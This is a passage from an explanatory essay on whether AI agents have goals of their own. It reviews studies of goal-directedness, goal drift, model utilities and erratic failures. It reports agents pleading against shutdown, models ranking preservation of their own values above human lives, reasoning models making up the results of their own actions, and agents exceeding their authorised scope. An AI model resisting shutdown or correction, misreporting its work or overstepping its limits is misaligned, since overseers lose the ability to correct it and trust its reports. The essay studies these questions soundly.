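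Judgement learned on checkable tasks may instead carry over to other tasks. A model that has learned to abandon a failing approach to a mathematics problem might also learn to abandon a failing experiment. The rejected papers are evidence that this carry-over was still poor in mid-2026. But OpenAI's figures don't fit the rule that agents do well only where a program can check the answer. According to TechRadar, agents completed 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis tasks without help, compared with 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure, where the code is usually easier to test than a piece of analysis.

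The communication tasks may have been shorter, or the AI classifier may have accepted a plausible report more readily than a program that crashed. To find out, OpenAI could ask experts to grade a sample of tasks of each kind, matched for length, without seeing the classifier's verdicts. If the agents kept their lead in analysis, that would be good evidence that their abilities extend beyond the work that is easiest to reward.

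OpenAI's interviews suggest that agents are beginning to contribute ideas as well as labour. Researchers said that people came up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, helped produce key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. Those working on the later stages of training and on safety still credited people with all the main ideas. One pretraining researcher thought they were still better than the agents at recognising which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

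## Do agents pursue goals of their own?

Suppose a company tells a booking agent to get its staff to a conference as cheaply as possible. The agent has a goal in a weak sense if it uses its abilities to find cheap flights. It has a goal in a stronger sense if it is still looking for cheap flights three weeks later, after hundreds of emails from staff who would rather fly business class. It would have a goal of its own if it kept working towards something nobody had asked for, such as staying switched on, no matter what job the company gave it.

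An agent may work hard on the goal in its prompt but lose track of it within a week. Another may keep to its goal for months and have no aims left when the job ends. The worry that long-term planning agents will try to control their own reward is about aims nobody asked for, so an agent's performance on assigned goals isn't enough to tell whether the worry is justified.

### Two readings of the same behaviour

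The booking agent might write to its manager, "Please don't shut me down before I finish." Whether it wants to keep running depends partly on what we mean by "wanting".

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in saying a system has goals when this helps us predict what it will do. He called this the intentional stance. Most of us, for example, would predict a chess program's moves better by assuming that it wants to win than by reading its code. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea. On this view, the agent's message alone is weak evidence that it wants to keep running. The evidence is stronger if assuming that it wants this also predicts its other choices, such as picking slow jobs over quick ones.

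*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) describes language models as playing roles. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) summarises this as the idea that a model is a mixture of a vast number of possible characters, with no single stable identity. Stories in which a machine pleads for its life are common, so an agent that does the same may be continuing such a story. This view is close to the simulator account of language models.

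The two readings predict the same behaviour while the role lasts, but they can predict different behaviour when it changes. If the company rewrites the prompt to describe the agent as dull office software and the agent stops pleading, the role explains the pleading well. If the agent keeps avoiding shutdown in many different roles, even when this makes its work harder, role-playing explains very little.

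An agent that is playing a role can still do harm. For example, if it has a company credit card, it can spend real money. A role can also be durable. Developers train a chatbot to play much the same assistant in every conversation, and Ajayi and colleagues cite research suggesting that such characters correspond to stable patterns inside the network.

### Measuring effort towards an assigned goal

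An agent that does badly may lack the skill for the job, or it may not be using the skill it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (result the model's skills allow − random result)

In one task designed by Everitt and colleagues, a model has up to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall, and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can't see the heights, but it can measure each block as often as it likes. The measurements have a typical error of 10%, and averaging four of them halves this. The researchers also tested measurement separately by asking the model only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured as carefully in the larger task.

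With five blocks, two chosen at random make a tower averaging 15 cm, while a builder who knew every height would average 17.5 cm. If a model measures well enough to average 17.4 cm but its towers average only 16.8 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.8 − 15) / (17.4 − 15), or 0.75. A model that measured less accurately and could average only 16.8 cm would score 1 for the same towers, because it did as well as its skill allowed.

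Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, on this task and three others with blocks. Most of the models didn't fully use their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure again, and built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full effort. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

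The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order when Everitt and colleagues measured how persistently each one rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that effort is a fairly general trait of a model, at least in tasks with blocks. The cause of low effort is less clear. Training may have taught a model to finish quickly or keep its answers short, which would compete with the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures only pursuit of the prompt's goal. They also left out reasoning models, which often made up the results of their own actions, so the scores are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

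### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a formula. For a decision with n options, they calculate the average of

log q(action) − log(1/n)

Here q(action) is the probability that the best goal-based prediction gave to the action the system took, and 1/n is the probability from a blind guess. To find the best prediction, they consider agents at every level of success in achieving the goal, assume each agent's choices are otherwise as random as possible, and keep the level that best predicts the system's behaviour.

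In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right. If the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the best goal-based prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual move is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. A blind guess averages ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. One that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because its moves can be predicted just as well from whether they lead to the cheese.

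The scores add up over separate decisions, so ten choices like the one made by the 80% mouse would total 1.9. A long task therefore offers more evidence of a goal than a short one. No system can score above zero for a goal that its actions don't affect.

The result depends on how the observer describes the situation. Suppose the 80% mouse always follows its nose, but its nose is wrong a fifth of the time. An observer who leaves the faulty nose out of the description gets 0.19, while one who includes it gets 0.69. The result also depends on which goals the observer considers, because almost any consistent behaviour is the best way to achieve some goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, a critique from 2025, disputes the definition and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

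The measure can still be useful despite this objection, because two observers who agree on a description can compare explanations, such as "this agent wants cheap flights" and "this agent wants to stay switched on", by how well each predicts the agent's choices. The practical difficulty is greater, because MacDermott and colleagues demonstrated their method on small artificial problems, and nobody could list everything that might affect an office agent's decisions.

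### Drifting away from a goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents hold to an assigned goal. They put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund and told each one either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal, but no direct instruction to switch. The drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal. If the share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

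Agents told to maximise profits had drift scores from 0.51 to 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions scored from 0.25 to 0.37. The scores were much lower when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal", so some of the drift may have been a reasonable response to a vague instruction. The emails came from the fund's stakeholders and employees, and a human manager might also change course if enough of them objected.

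The results of another version of the test are harder to explain this way. Arike and colleagues told the agents to pursue profits temporarily, as a step towards cutting emissions, and then return to the original goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this well even after 64 quarters of profit-seeking (more than 90,000 tokens). In 240 runs it never drifted in its new investments, though in the hardest conditions it kept slightly too many of its old shares. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. In general, the agents were worse at selling polluting shares than at avoiding new ones.

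Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking period with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main problem. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's past replies with gibberish, drift increased with the number of gibberish replies. The agents seemed to be continuing the pattern in their own records, much as models make more errors when their context contains earlier ones. This explanation is only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant.

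If this explanation is right, GPT-4o mini kept pursuing profit mainly because it had already been doing so. Yet when Arike and colleagues asked for its goal at the end of the hardest test, its answer usually matched profit-seeking. On Dennett's view, the model now had that goal, because assuming so predicts both its trades and its answer. A model can apparently acquire a goal that nobody intended by imitating its own earlier actions, although this goal began as an instruction and might not have lasted without the text of the conversation.

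Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted so little from its goal that Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare newer models. Current agents work for much longer and would need a longer and more complicated test.

### Values that nobody chose

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argued that language models already have value systems of their own. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model preferred. They then looked for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would explain the choices:

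P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

In this formula, μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities of 2 and 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better, and their preferences were less contradictory. The largest models preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x in fewer than 1% of the sets of three that Mazeika and colleagues sampled. More alarmingly, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also tended to choose against outcomes in which their values would change, though Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models actively resist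 such changes.

The exchange rates are less reliable than they look. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of saving *N* lives in a country with a curve of the form *a* ln *N* + *b*. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between their lives is *e* raised to the power of the difference in *b*, divided by *a*. When *a* is small, a slight difference in utility therefore produces a huge difference in lives.

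In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether such preferences stay the same when the task changes. They gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, choices between 50 outcomes, sometimes with no context and sometimes as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Saving a life, for instance, still ranked above receiving money. But on average about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across contexts was about 2.5 times the lowest.

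Claude Sonnet 4.6's rankings changed more across contexts than any other model's. In a school essay, for six of seven world regions, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions in a video script and for none in the other three contexts. Someone who tested only school essays might conclude that the model cares more about its values than about most people's lives, but would conclude the opposite from news articles alone. Trhlik and colleagues can't tell whether the model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user wanted to read. On the role-play account, the two may be hard to distinguish.

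In a different test, Ajayi and colleagues wrote 100 "ladders" of seven outcomes, each better than the last, and had models choose between each step and each of 30 unrelated outcomes. A model with coherent preferences should choose a better step at least as often as a worse one. So for each unrelated outcome, a ladder's seven choice rates pass only if the rate never falls as the steps improve.

| Model | Series that passed, without reasoning | Series that passed, with reasoning |
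| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

In direct comparisons, all of these models put the steps in the right order at least 95% of the time, but their preferences did not carry over consistently to other comparisons. The largest GPT-5.4 model was less coherent than Mini, which counts against the claim that coherence grows with scale. Reasoning helped most of these models but not GLM-4.5.

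The test is strict, however, because a series has six chances to fail. If reversals are independent, Opus 4.6's 80.1% means it gets about 96% of the individual steps right, and GPT-5.4's 58.6% corresponds to about 91%. These models' preferences have a clear direction but also a fair number of local contradictions, which were most common on subjects such as religion and personal freedom, where people also disagree.

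Two other studies suggest the same thing. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, question whether the cultural values that surveys find in language models come from the models or from the survey design. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) put models in situations where two values clashed and found that their choices were flexible within limits. For example, the models gave less weight to independence under pressure, but defended it as a principle when the question described it negatively.

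Mazeika and colleagues were probably right that models have some general leanings that no developer wrote down. Their critics make it hard to believe that a model carries precise exchange rates from one job to the next. Even a perfectly stable preference isn't yet a goal. A model gives up nothing by choosing option A in a questionnaire, and the choice has no effect. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time, but these answers were still only statements. An agent would show evidence of a goal if it spent its time or budget bringing about an outcome it had ranked highly when its task didn't call for it.

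### Systematic and random failures

An agent with a hidden aim should fail in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore asked how much of a model's error is systematic and how much is random. They used a standard identity from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a booking agent should spend exactly $1,000 on a trip, and we run it four times:

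| Spending in the four runs | Bias² | Variance | Share of error due to variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,200, $1,200, $1,200, $1,200 | 40,000 | 0 | 0% |
| $1,100, $1,300, $1,100, $1,300 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 20% |
| $800, $1,200, $800, $1,200 | 0 | 40,000 | 100% |

The agent in the top row might prefer expensive hotels, while the one in the bottom row is just erratic. Hägele and colleagues call the measure in the last column "error-incoherence". They measured it for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, using science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question or task.

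A larger share of the models' errors was random when they reasoned or acted for longer. This was partly because hard questions take longer, but even among attempts at the same question, longer attempts were more erratic than shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes erratic behaviour, since an attempt may run long because the model has already gone wrong. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, the random share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it much more, but an agent can't use averaging on an action it has already taken, such as a purchase.

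Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they were about as erratic or more so, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The breakdown in which a vending-machine agent tried to report its own daily fee to the FBI fits this description.

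However, their measure is the share of the error that is random, and the size of the systematic error matters too. If a better model cuts the total error from 100 to 20 and the random share rises from 50% to 80%, the systematic error falls from 50 to 4. Even a small systematic error could do great damage if it appeared only when the stakes were high.

The measure can also miss a hidden aim, because it compares answers with a known target. An agent that secretly favoured one hotel chain might book a different hotel every time, and its choices would look random until someone checked who owned the hotels. Hägele and colleagues also warn that if developers reward the wrong thing during training, a more capable model will pursue it more reliably, and systematic errors could come to dominate.

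### When agents exceed their authority

In 2026, agents at several laboratories acted beyond their authorised scope. These incidents show that the harm from such actions doesn't depend on whether an agent has goals of its own.

Cases where an agent exceeds its authority are weaker evidence that it has goals of its own. The agent may overstep because doing so helps it finish the assigned job. Its goal is then still the one in its prompt, but it gives too little weight to everything else. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical rules require us not to pursue a goal by every available means. Making money is good, for example, but not by fraud. An agent that oversteps in this way has the opposite problem from the early 2025 models they tested, which tried too little. An agent might also misunderstand its limits, repeat a pattern from its earlier actions, or play a character who breaks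 rules. A habit of chasing high scores in any task, by any means, would come closer to a goal that nobody gave it.

Developers could tell some of these explanations apart by giving an agent the same opportunity to overstep during different assignments. If it oversteps only when this helps with the current job, the assigned goal is enough to explain its behaviour. If it seeks the same unauthorised result across many jobs, prompts and roles, even when this makes the job harder, it is much more plausible that it has a goal of its own.

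Good behaviour wouldn't rule out a hidden aim, just as it wouldn't in the escape tests that Cohen criticised. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore examines what models represent internally as well as what they do. Whether an agent has its own aims affects what developers should do. Clearer limits may be enough for an agent that misunderstood its instructions, but an agent with its own aims would have a reason to look for ways around those limits.
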